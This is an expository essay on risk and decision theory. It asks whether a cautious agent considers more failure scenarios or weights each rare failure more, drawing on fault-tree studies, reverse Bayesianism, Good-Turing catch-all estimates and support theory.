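# Considering more failure scenarios versus giving each rare failure more weight

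## Two ways a rare failure can count for more in a decision

A decision under risk is a choice whose outcome the chooser, or agent, cannot know in advance. The agent may be a person buying insurance, a team of engineers approving a launch, or a program planning its next move. Agents differ in how much they will give up to avoid a rare failure, and a more capable agent may give up more. One possible explanation is that it thinks of more ways to fail. Another is that it gives each rare failure more weight when it chooses.

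People easily confuse the two claims because both predict that an agent will spend more on safeguards and take fewer gambles. If one agent is more cautious than another only because it considers more possible failures, sharing its list should make them equally cautious. If it gives each failure more weight, the difference will remain even when both agree on what could happen and how likely it is. No field has a name for this contrast. Psychologists, decision theorists, risk engineers and researchers who study language models have each worked on parts of it, mostly while studying other questions.

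Much of the vocabulary for the first claim comes from risk engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a table that lists each scenario with its probability and damage. A *scenario* is one specific way a failure could happen. *Breadth of search* is the number of distinct scenarios an agent generates and checks before deciding. A *scenario probability* is the agent's estimate of how likely one scenario is, and the *total estimated risk* is its estimate of the probability that at least one of them occurs.

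Any such table is incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 assessment of accident risks at American nuclear plants, had objected that the real list of scenarios is infinite and that the dangerous ones might be those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a line to the table for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. This replaces an open-ended worry with a number that can be revised on evidence, though they admitted that it looks at first like a logical trick. Every year of operation without a surprise is a reason to lower that number. An agent's *catch-all* is the probability it reserves for failures it has not specified.

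### Probabilities and weights

Kaplan and Garrick defined probability by comparison with a lottery basket. A probability of 0.632, whether for a horse race or a reactor, means the degree of confidence someone has of getting number 632 or lower when drawing blindly from 1,000 numbered coupons. Frequencies also provide a test of the person making the estimates. An agent's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often events happen, so that events it gives 2%, for example, happen about 2% of the time.

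A *decision weight* is the number by which an agent multiplies an outcome's value when choosing. In expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, this weight is the outcome's probability. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) allowed the weight of an unlikely outcome to exceed its probability, to describe how people actually choose.

*The Psychology of Tail Events*, by the finance economist Barberis, separates the two steps with an example. A person judges the probability of an event to be, say, 0.002 when it is really 0.001. When making a decision, the person then gives the event a weight even higher than 0.002. The first step concerns beliefs and the second preferences. Barberis calls it a common misconception that the second step is just more overestimation. In the experiments that Kahneman and Tversky used to motivate their theory, participants knew the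 exact odds, so mistaken beliefs cannot explain their choices.

Calibration applies only to the first step. Good enough records can show that the 0.002 is twice the true frequency. They can't show that a weight of 0.003 is wrong in the same sense, because the weight may also express how much the agent minds that the bad outcome is possible at all. Barberis writes that overestimation is a mistake, but that it is less clear whether overweighting is one.

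In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) lets an outcome's weight in a decision differ from its probability. She separates utilities (how much the agent values each outcome), probabilities, and an attitude to risk. In her example, a man chooses between a dull, stable job, worth 4 units of utility to him, and a start-up that has a 0.2 chance of failing and leaving him with 1. The start-up's other outcomes are better, and its expected utility is 4.01, just above the job's. Buchak treats the start-up as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements, and weights each improvement by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the man squares those probabilities, an improvement with a 0.8 chance gets a weight of 0.64. That leaves the failure with a weight of 0.36, although he still believes its probability is 0.2. The start-up is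 now worth 3.10 to him, so he takes the job.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists the main complaints against theories like Buchak's: they violate principles of choice that many find intuitively correct, they can lead an agent to turn down free information, and they can lead it to plan one thing and later do another. Decision theorists are still developing the approach, for example in Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026). But someone who doubts that the approach is rational can still accept that if an agent's preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms, they determine one probability function and, separately, one risk function. This result helps separate the two claims because it makes belief and weight distinct quantities, both of which an observer can in principle recover from the agent's choices.

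*What are we weighting for?* (2020) makes the boundary less clear by considering an agent who must estimate probabilities from a limited run of observations. If an event has an even chance, a run of 100 will nearly always contain between 35 and 65 instances, so the estimate will be off by a modest fraction. A very rare event will nearly always turn up once or not at all, so the relative error is far larger. A cautious agent might add the standard error to each estimate before choosing, which raises the rare event's estimate proportionally more. This extra weight expresses doubt about the estimate, whereas Buchak's expresses an attitude to the outcomes. In both cases the agent acts on a number that differs from its best estimate, and only the best estimate is meant to be calibrated.

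### Three agents

Suppose a system can fail in several mutually exclusive ways, and any failure costs 1,000. Suppose also that the agents value money in proportion to its amount. Then the most an agent will pay to remove a failure is 1,000 times the weight it gives that failure.

Agent A sees two possible failures and believes each has a probability of 0.01. Agent B has searched more widely and sees eight: the same two, which it puts at 0.009 each, and six new ones at 0.003 each. A and B both use their probabilities as their decision weights. Agent C sees only A's two failures and agrees that each has a probability of 0.01, but gives each a decision weight of 0.018.

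| Agent | Failures it sees | Probability of each | Weight of each | Total estimated risk | Price to remove all the risk it sees | Price to remove the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 0.009 for two, 0.003 for six | same as probability | 0.036 | 36 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 36 | 18 |

The last column shows how B and C differ, even though their total spending on safety makes them look equally cautious. For protection against the first failure alone, B pays slightly less than A does, and C pays nearly twice as much.

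B's row is sound, though people tend to find it odd that B gives each failure A knows of a lower probability than A does, yet expects more failures overall. Suppose B's probabilities are calibrated and the system runs 10,000 times. The first failure on A's list will happen about 90 times, not the 100 that A expected, but there will be about 360 failures in all, compared with the 200 that A expected. A slightly overestimates each failure on its list and badly underestimates the total because the list is short.

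C and B also get different protection for their 36. If all eight failures are real, C has spent all 36 on two of them and done nothing about the other six.

C's weights are not far-fetched. An agent of Buchak's kind that squares its probabilities, faced with the same two failures at 0.01 each, would pay 39.6 to remove both and 19.7 to remove the first. (The second price is not exactly half of the first because in her theory an outcome's weight depends on what else might happen.)

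### When a longer list raises the total

The total rises whenever new scenarios add more probability than the old ones lose. B's additions come to 6 × 0.003 = 0.018 and its cuts to 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, so its total rises by 0.016. If B's search had also led it to cut the original two scenarios to 0.001 each, the cuts would have equalled the additions and the total would have stayed at 0.02. A's whole list adds up to only 0.02, so new scenarios that add up to more than that would raise the total even if A cut its old estimates to zero.

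An agent can also cut its catch-all, the probability it reserves for failures it cannot name. A had no catch-all. If it had reserved 0.016, its total would have been 0.036 from the start, and finding the six new scenarios would have moved probability from the reserve to named scenarios without changing the total. (Theorists disagree about how an agent ought to make such revisions.) So the first claim depends on a further assumption, because a wider search makes an agent more cautious on average only if the agent had set aside too little for failures it had not thought of.

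Engineers have long suspected that analysts do set aside too little. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) looked back on more than sixty years in the field and named incompleteness as the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that could produce it. As a rule of thumb, NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends treating a calculated system failure probability of one in a billion or lower as fictitious, because it generally means that the analysts have missed likelier ways for the system to fail.

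A longer list can also raise the total by mistake. The prices in the table rest on adding probabilities, and simple addition is right only when no two scenarios can happen together. Take a plant that loses cooling if its power fails or if its pump stops. Say the probability of a power failure is 0.02 and that of a stopped pump is 0.03. Adding them gives 0.05. But if half of all power failures also stop the pump, the two happen together with probability 0.01, and the sum has counted those cases twice. The correct rule subtracts the overlap:

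P(power fails or pump stops) = 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.04

If every power failure stopped the pump, the answer would be 0.03, and listing power failure separately would have added nothing to the risk.

The plain sum can therefore overstate the total but never understate it, and NASA's engineers accept it as a conservative approximation. It is also accurate when failures are rare and independent. If B's eight failures were independent instead of mutually exclusive, the probability of at least one would be 0.0355, compared with a sum of 0.036. The errors that matter come from shared causes. A mind that is good at variations on a theme will produce many scenarios with the same cause, such as twenty descriptions of one power cut, and these do not make its search broad. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick wanted no event to appear under two categories in their table.

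Searching for failure scenarios can also lower the risk. Kaplan and Garrick wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards, and counted awareness as a safeguard, so a hole in the road around the corner is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. They also describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. Before he knew, he would have said that reaching in carried no risk. Learning about the snake would have greatly raised his estimate of the risk but lowered his actual risk, because he would have kept his hand out.

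The same thing happens in engineering. A fault tree identifies the smallest combinations of component failures that are enough to bring the system down. NASA recommends using these combinations to design recovery procedures, since repairing any one component stops its combination from causing the failure. Garrick wanted analysts to work out recovery scenarios as carefully as accident scenarios. Suppose B, while compiling its list of eight, notices a shut-off valve that would prevent four of the new failures and halve the probability of the original two. B's total becomes 2 × 0.0045 + 2 × 0.003 = 0.015, which is below A's, so its wider search has given it reason to be bolder.

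### What a study has to measure

Neither spending on safety nor the price of removing a single failure is enough to separate the two claims. A fourth agent, D, could see the original two failures and believe that each has a probability of 0.018. D would then pay 36 to remove both and 18 to remove the first, as C does. The only way to tell them apart is to find out what probability they assign to each failure, which is 0.01 for C and 0.018 for D. If the true figure is near 0.01, D has made an error, but C may not have.

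Barberis describes this problem in real markets. Many people buy home insurance with a low deductible, paying a higher premium to bear less of any loss themselves. They may be giving a possible claim more weight than its probability, or they may think a claim is more likely than it is. He notes that every application of probability weighting he reviews can also be explained by beliefs in this way, and that the reliable data on beliefs needed to settle the matter directly are hard to get.

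People can overestimate how likely a rare event is and still give it too little weight in their choices. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation of rare events* (Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2017) replicated earlier work showing this pattern. A researcher who measures only beliefs or only choices therefore can't reliably infer one from the other.

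So a study that bears on both claims needs to measure how many distinct scenarios the agent considered, what probability it gave to each (and to the catch-all, if it had one), and how much weight each carried when it chose. It also has to track how the agent values the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin-flip between none and two, but for different reasons. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. Likewise, an agent that would be ruined by losing 1,000 may pay far more than 10 to avoid a 0.01 chance of that loss, even if it has the probability right and gives it ordinary weight.

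Few studies measure all of this, and they differ in what they mean by a smarter agent. Some mean a person with a higher score on a reasoning test, and others mean one with a larger memory capacity or more time to think. In work on language models, it may be a model with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or one that reasons for longer before it answers. There is little reason to expect these to have the same effect. Extra thinking time could plausibly lengthen the list of scenarios without changing the weight each one gets, while skill with numbers might bring those weights closer to the probabilities but add no scenarios.

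## Learning of a failure nobody had thought of

An engineer knows of two ways her plant can fail in the coming year and gives each a probability of 0.01. The two can't happen together, so she puts the total risk of failure at 0.02 and the probability of a year of normal running at 0.98. Then a supplier tells her about a third kind of failure, which she had never thought of. She can't use Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to account for it, because the rule only moves probability among possibilities she already had in mind. Philosophers and economists call learning of a new possibility *awareness growth*.

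### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, put it this way. Take any two incompatible possibilities, A and B, that the agent already had in mind and thought had some chance of being true. The ratio between their probabilities should be the same after the discovery (P⁺) as before it (P):

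P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the engineer gives the new failure a probability of 0.02. That leaves 0.98 for everything she had considered before, so she multiplies each old probability by 0.98. The probability of each known failure falls from 0.0100 to 0.0098, the probability of normal running falls from 0.98 to 0.9604, and her total estimated risk rises from 0.0200 to 0.0396.

The name comes from running ordinary Bayesian learning backwards. Usually, evidence rules something out and the agent scales up the probabilities of the remaining possibilities. If the engineer later found out that the third failure was impossible, she would divide her remaining probabilities by 0.98 and return to 0.01 for each known failure. Learning of a new failure should lower her estimates for the known ones because she still gives each a 0.01 chance in a year without the new failure, but now realises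 that such a year is not certain.

The rule determines how the engineer lowers her other probabilities to accommodate the new failure, but she has to choose the new failure's probability, 0.02, on other grounds. She also has to describe normal running as a possibility of its own, not merely as "neither known failure happens". Steele and Stefánsson leave negations out of the rule because an agent that kept the ratio between the probabilities of a failure and its negation could never lower the probability of either.

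If an agent has no catch-all and follows this rule, every discovery raises its total probability of failure and lowers each older estimate. When the new failure gets probability n, a total of T rises to T + n(1 − T). Like agent B in the earlier example, the engineer would now pay slightly less to remove a known failure, but nearly twice as much to remove all the risk she sees.

### Drawing on a reserve

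A colleague of hers knows the same two failures but has also set aside a catch-all of 0.03, so his total is 0.05 from the start. When he hears about the third failure, he moves 0.02 from the catch-all to the new scenario. This leaves 0.01 in the catch-all, and his total and his estimates for the old failures don't change.

A surprise this large might convince him that the plant has more hidden failures than he had allowed for, and he might raise the reserve back to 0.03. If he scales everything else down in proportion to make room, his total rises to about 0.069.

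| | Engineer, before | Engineer, after | Colleague, before | Colleague, after | Colleague, reserve restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each known failure | 0.0100 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |
| New failure | not considered | 0.0200 | not considered | 0.0200 | 0.0196 |
| Catch-all | none | none | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |
| Normal running | 0.9800 | 0.9604 | 0.9500 | 0.9500 | 0.9308 |
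| Total estimated risk | 0.0200 | 0.0396 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0692 |

So a discovery can raise the total even for someone who planned for discoveries. But he shouldn't expect his total to rise *on average* just because he searches. Suppose he is about to spend a month looking for new failures. He thinks he has a one in four chance of finding one, and he knows that a find would push his total to 0.0692. An empty search then has to lower it, to about 0.0436, because today's total should equal the average of the totals he might end up with:

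0.25 × 0.0692 + 0.75 × 0.0436 = 0.05

If the average were higher than 0.05, he would already have grounds for the higher figure and should adopt it before he starts. This ignores any repairs he makes along the way. An agent whose total rises after nearly every search has therefore been reserving too little probability for causes missing from the list, as people tend to do. The engineer with no catch-all is in this position, and she can't foresee the rise herself, though anyone who has watched her make a few discoveries could.

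The central puzzle in Steele and Stefánsson's book *Beyond Uncertainty* is how to plan for a discovery without knowing what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can't predict what they will become aware of. But they argue that people can learn to recognise when they have probably missed something, and can take this into account when they choose.

### When a discovery changes the old odds

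Both engineers treated the new failure as unrelated to the ones they knew. Steele and Stefánsson object that discoveries are often related to what an agent already believes, and that reverse Bayesianism gives the wrong answer in those cases.

In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late. You become convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may have been planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not crossed your mind. A party would explain the evidence that had pointed to an affair, so you now think an affair is less likely, relative to warm friendship, than you did before. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed, and you have done nothing irrational.

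The same can happen at the plant. Suppose the known failures are a burst pipe and a seized pump, and the engineer gives the burst pipe a probability of 0.01, mostly because of an unexplained drop in the pressure reading last month. The supplier then tells her that the pressure sensor can fail, which would shut down the plant and would also explain last month's reading. She might lower her estimate for the pipe to 0.004, keep the pump at 0.0098 and give the sensor failure 0.02, for a total of 0.0338. The rule would have given 0.0396. If the supplier had instead told her about a kind of corrosion that also weakens pipes, she might have raised her estimate for the pipe.

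Defenders of the rule could say that "the two are having an affair" becomes a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so no old ratio has changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc and think it removes most of what makes the rule interesting. Defenders could also split the episode into two steps, in which you first make room for the party by lowering your old probabilities in proportion, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the second step would be odd, spontaneous learning, since no new evidence arrives between the two.

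The second dispute hardly matters to the engineer, because she ends up with the same numbers whether she gets there in one step or two. She needs to know when she can keep the old ratios. Steele and Stefánsson concede that the ratio between two possibilities should stay the same when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between them. They also note that Karni and Vierø, like the philosophers who adopted similar rules, mostly worked with restricted cases, such as new possibilities that are inconsistent with all the old ones. So the engineer should check whether the new failure explains any of the evidence behind her old estimates, or shares a cause with the old failures, before she scales everything down by 2%.

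### Putting a number on "something else"

The colleague's method depends on a probability for failures he could not describe, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can have good grounds for such a number. De Canson (2024) collects their objections in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the probability of the catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is "none of the above". Richard Bradley asked on what basis we could choose a number when we know nothing about the possibilities we are missing. We usually test a hypothesis by asking how likely it makes the evidence, and it is hard to see how likely the catch-all makes anything. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn concluded that the catch-all should get an indefinite probability or none.

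Steele and Stefánsson also worry that the idea of a catch-all may not make sense. To understand "everything else", an agent seems to need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, but by assumption it can't articulate some of them. They admit that this objection may prove too much, since people hold opinions about plenty of things they can't spell out. They allow that an agent *may* have a catch-all, but doubt that rationality requires one.

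De Canson thinks standard Bayesian theory already requires a catch-all. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories is given a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. In the standard theory, anyone with a probability for a proposition must also have one for its negation. This person can consider "a novel or poems", so they must also have a probability for "neither". When they hear about short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". On her view, all awareness growth works like this. The agent learns to distinguish possibilities it had lumped together, and the space of possibilities stays the same size. The colleague's bookkeeping follows this pattern exactly. By the same reasoning, the engineer also had a catch-all but gave it a probability of zero.

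As for the number, de Canson replies that we can know something about a possibility without knowing what it contains. If the person who gave the book loves experimental literature, "neither a novel nor poems" may be the most likely answer. A physicist who knows that many past theories were abandoned has reason to expect that nobody has formulated the right theory yet. She adds that ordinary propositions can be just as hard to assess. Someone who has never discussed novels or poetry with the giver may have no idea which is more likely.

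This seems right but incomplete, and it applies better to engineering than to physics. A case in Steele and Stefánsson's book supports her view, though they use it to make a different point. In the 1920s Australians released a moth to eat an invasive cactus, and it worked. Some other species introduced there to control pests did a lot of damage. A conservationist considering releasing a new insect today may be unable to name the harm it would do, but the record gives her a reason to allow for it.

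Reverse Bayesianism fails even if de Canson is right. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, a filmgoer expects a thriller or a comedy in French or German, and then realises that the language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely, relative to a comedy, than it did before, even though she has only subdivided possibilities she already had.

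### Counting the kinds seen only once

Where there is a record of past incidents, the *Good–Turing estimate* gives a simple way to size the reserve. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a group of similar plants has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them into kinds, and 12 of the incidents are the only one of their kind. The estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is the number of one-offs divided by the number of incidents:

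12 / 200 = 0.06

Someone who had seen 199 of the 200 incidents would be surprised by the remaining one if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of 12 of the 200, or 6%. If the next incident comes from the same source as the others, it should be a surprise about equally often. Because this estimate rests on only 12 incidents, chance alone could easily move it by a couple of percentage points.

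The 6% is a share of incidents, so it has to be converted into a probability for the catch-all. If the kinds of failure already on record have a combined probability of 0.02 for the coming year, a reserve of about 0.0013 makes new kinds 6% of the total. By reserving 0.03, a much larger amount, the colleague was predicting that 60% of failures would be of a new kind, which would fit a record with 120 one-offs. Even 0.0013 may be too much for the catch-all alone, because that figure also covers unrecorded kinds of failure that an analyst has already thought of and listed.

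The estimate rests on demanding assumptions. Incidents must be independent and come from a process that doesn't change, so the estimate is less reliable when a plant gets new equipment or changes how it operates. Repairs also distort it, because a fault that engineers fix permanently after its first appearance remains a one-off. People must report unfamiliar incidents as reliably as familiar ones and sort them consistently. An analyst who files every leak under the valve it came from will have more one-offs, and so a larger reserve, than one who files them all under "leaks". The estimate also covers only the next incident and doesn't measure how bad a new kind of failure would be, which often matters most.

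Even so, it answers part of the philosophers' complaint. An engineer can give a defensible probability for "something new" without describing it, if she has a long record and good reason to think the future will resemble that record. A physicist wondering about theories nobody has formulated has no comparable record to count.

### Surprises from an urn

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that tested whether people keep the old ratios in practice. Participants could earn money by giving accurate estimates.

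The first experiment had 344 participants, students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. The researchers told some of them that an urn held exactly two prizes, and warned the others that new balls might be added. Participants watched 20 draws from the urn, which contained 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, and then estimated the probability of each prize. The two estimates did not have to add up to 1, so any shortfall served as a catch-all for other prizes. The researchers then brought out a hidden second urn and tipped its 15 balls into the first. These carried a new prize, worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others.

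The new balls left the mix of old ones untouched, so the ratio between the old prizes should have stayed at two to three. Participants lowered their estimates for both old prizes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. In three of the four groups, the researchers found no systematic change in the ratio. In the fourth, whose members had been warned and then saw the high prize, 61 people out of 100 moved the ratio one way and 29 the other, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance. The shifts were small, though. According to slides on the work by Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023), also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, the average change was at most about 0.04 in any group, compared with a true ratio of 0.67.

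This supports the rule as a description of the average person. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because only about a fifth of the participants kept their ratio exactly constant. The researchers point out that doing so takes some arithmetic.

Almost nobody had kept a reserve. Before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 gave estimates that added up to exactly 1. Among those who had been warned about new balls, 182 of 193 did so. Some of them may have expected an addition later and still thought that the urn held only two prizes for now. After the surprise a few people became warier. In the group that had been warned and then saw the low prize, 17 of 93 raised their reserve and 3 lowered it, going by the slides. (The 2020 paper has different counts, on which the change is not statistically reliable.)

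The warning did affect what people thought the urn was worth. Before the second urn appeared, the researchers asked each participant for the lowest price at which they would sell the right to a draw. Those who had been warned named about 135 to 138 tokens on average, and the others about 110. So the warning made people less inclined to play safe, even though nearly all of those warned gave no probability to something unknown turning up. The researchers read this as hope outweighing fear. However, every prize was a gain, and they add that people tend to ask higher selling prices for more uncertain gambles anyway.

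In the second experiment, 174 participants at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. Each urn held 100 marbles in two to four colours, and participants did not know which colours were inside. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles there were of each colour they had seen. Unlike in the first experiment, they also had to state a catch-all, which was their estimate of how many marbles were of colours they had not seen.

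Once again, the ratios between known colours showed no systematic change when a new colour turned up, after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. This was partly because many participants kept their old estimates, which a button on the screen made easy. The catch-all shrank by about 0.7 marbles with each draw and by a further 8 with each colour discovered. About a third of the participants still expected a new colour after the thirtieth draw. That was too cautious for these urns, because even the rarest colours had 12 marbles, and a colour that common has only about a 2% chance of not appearing in 30 draws.

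Participants with higher cognitive ability kept smaller reserves, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They were no better or worse than others at keeping the ratios constant. Late in the task, a smaller reserve was usually closer to the truth, so keeping one doesn't mean they were less careful. But the result counts against any simple assumption that more able people set aside more for the unknown.

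When a new colour appeared, participants' estimate for that colour plus their remaining catch-all was between 1.23 and 2.32 times their previous catch-all. Becker and colleagues treat this as irrational, because splitting a possibility in two shouldn't make it more likely. But participants had also just seen new evidence. Suppose someone thinks an urn is equally likely to hold no marbles of unseen colours or 20 of them, and so sets their catch-all at 10. Drawing a new colour rules out the first option, so their estimate for everything outside the old colours should double to 20. Some of the increase may therefore have been sensible learning, like that which led the colleague at the plant to top up his reserve.

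In both experiments, the old urn was clearly still in use after the surprise, so the discovery gave no evidence about the relative odds of the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule under these conditions. The published version of the study, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, also covers situations in which the original setup might have been replaced entirely. In those situations, participants eventually abandoned their earlier beliefs about the setup and adopted completely different ones.

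## The car that will not start: what listing more causes does to estimates

In the urn experiments, nearly everyone gave no probability to prizes they had not yet seen. But few people have experience with urns, while most know several reasons why a car might not start. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a car to test how much probability people leave for causes missing from the diagram they are shown.

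### Removing branches

The full fault tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh category, "all other problems", covered the rest. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the engine would not start, and estimated how many delays came from each category. Some saw a pruned tree with only three of the six branches. The instructions did not mention the missing branches but warned everyone that the main categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

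When branches are left out of the tree, their causes belong under "all other problems", so that category should grow by the total share those branches had. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers. The table compares 93 students who saw the full tree with 29 who saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

| Cause | Full tree | Pruned tree | Full-tree shares scaled up to fill the gap |
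|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | 0.316 |
| Other engine problems | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.124 |
| Starting system | 0.195 | (missing) | (missing) |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | (missing) | (missing) |
| Mischief | 0.051 | (missing) | (missing) |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.128 |

"All other problems" should have risen from 0.078 to 0.468, but it rose to just 0.140. The three missing branches had held 0.39 between them, and only about a sixth of that moved to "all other problems." The last column shows what the students would have answered if they had entirely forgotten the missing causes, such as a broken starter, and scaled up everything else in proportion. On average, their actual answers were very close to these figures.

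Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They gave "all other problems" 0.227, when it should have been 0.611. If they had forgotten the missing causes entirely, they would have given it 0.167, so they made some allowance for them, perhaps because people easily remember that a battery can die.

The researchers repeated the task with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 0.060. The 16 who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches gave it 0.215, but it should have been 0.441. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. With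 so few mechanics, the difference could be partly chance. Experience may have reduced the error, but most of it remained.

All these figures show how people divided up failures that had already happened, so they can't show whether a shorter list makes failure itself seem less likely. In a second study, which replicated these results, people who saw pruned trees also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

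### Why the remainder comes out too small

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. The first was *availability*. People judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and unlisted causes come to mind less easily. The second was ambiguity, because many causes could fit under more than one heading. Someone who thinks of a corroded starter cable may file it under "battery" if the tree has no starting branch. The third was credibility. People may trust that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes.

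Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was, and separately watched people think of causes and sort them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it where the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, although participants had definite ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

The result for credibility matters because trusting the diagram could have been reasonable. If an expert leaves starters off a list of causes, that is some evidence that starters rarely fail. Ambiguity about categories may explain some of the gap between 0.140 and 0.468, since a student who counts the starter cable under "battery" has not forgotten it.

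The benchmark of 0.468 is also questionable, because it came from other students and the experiment did not compare anyone's answers with garage records. The students who saw different trees contradicted each other, so at least one group was wrong, but the full tree might have led people to attribute too many failures to its branches. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 0.38 of failures to the starting, ignition and mischief branches, almost the same as the students' 0.39. This is somewhat reassuring, but the tree could have influenced the mechanics too.

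### Showing one branch as two

Fischhoff and colleagues also lengthened the tree without adding any causes, by splitting one branch into two. People judged the same causes to be more important when they appeared as two branches instead of one.

Removing branches showed that people assign too little probability to causes missing from the list, so a longer list can correct an error. But splitting a branch can also raise an estimate, even though it adds no new causes. If someone's estimate rises after they read a longer list, either effect or both may be responsible.

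Something similar can happen in public debate. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Leading scientists in the field drew attention to remote risks of contamination by newly created organisms, but soon regretted it because speculation grew more frightening while the dangers remained hypothetical.

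Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people lean towards giving every category they see an equal probability, which would explain the effect of splitting. With seven categories, an equal share is 0.14. If one of the seven is split in two, its parts make up two of eight categories and together get 0.25. Even someone who leans only partly towards equal shares will give a cause more probability when it is split.

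This bias would also shrink "all other problems" in a pruned tree, but it can't explain the whole result. The missing branches and "all other problems" made up four of the seven categories in the full tree, but only one of four in the pruned tree. Students who ignored what they knew about cars and divided the delays equally among the categories would have given these causes a share of 4/7 in the full tree and 1/4 in the pruned tree, a drop of 0.32. If each answer was an average of a considered estimate and an equal share, the drop would have been smaller. The actual drops were 0.33 and 0.38, so the students must also have overlooked some of the missing causes.

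### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a single account of both effects in *Support Theory* (1994). On their view, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description brings some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its *support*, written s. The judged probability of an event H, as opposed to its alternative A, is

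P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

*Unpacking* means replacing a general description of an event with a list of its specific forms. The theory assumes that this can raise support but never lower it:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ)

Listing causes may remind people of ones they had overlooked, or make the ones they remembered more vivid. "All other problems" covers several causes without naming them, so people give it a lower probability than the total they give those causes when each is listed.

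Suppose an engineer's support for "the plant will fail this year" is 1, and her support for "the plant will run normally" is 49. She judges the probability of failure to be 1/50, or 0.02. A colleague then asks about "a burst pipe, a seized pump or some other failure", which is the same event. If the new wording raises her support for failure to 1.5, her answer becomes 1.5/50.5, or about 0.03. If he also lists the different ways a normal year might go, and her support for a normal year also rises by half, to 73.5, her answer returns to 1.5/75, or 0.02.

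He could instead ask about each failure separately. Say her support is 0.8 for a burst pipe, 0.7 for a seized pump and 0.5 for anything else, and her support for the alternative is still 49 in each case. Her three answers are about 0.016, 0.014 and 0.010, which add up to 0.04, twice her estimate for the plant as a whole. This pattern, in which the judged probabilities of the parts add up to more than that of the whole, is called *subadditivity*.

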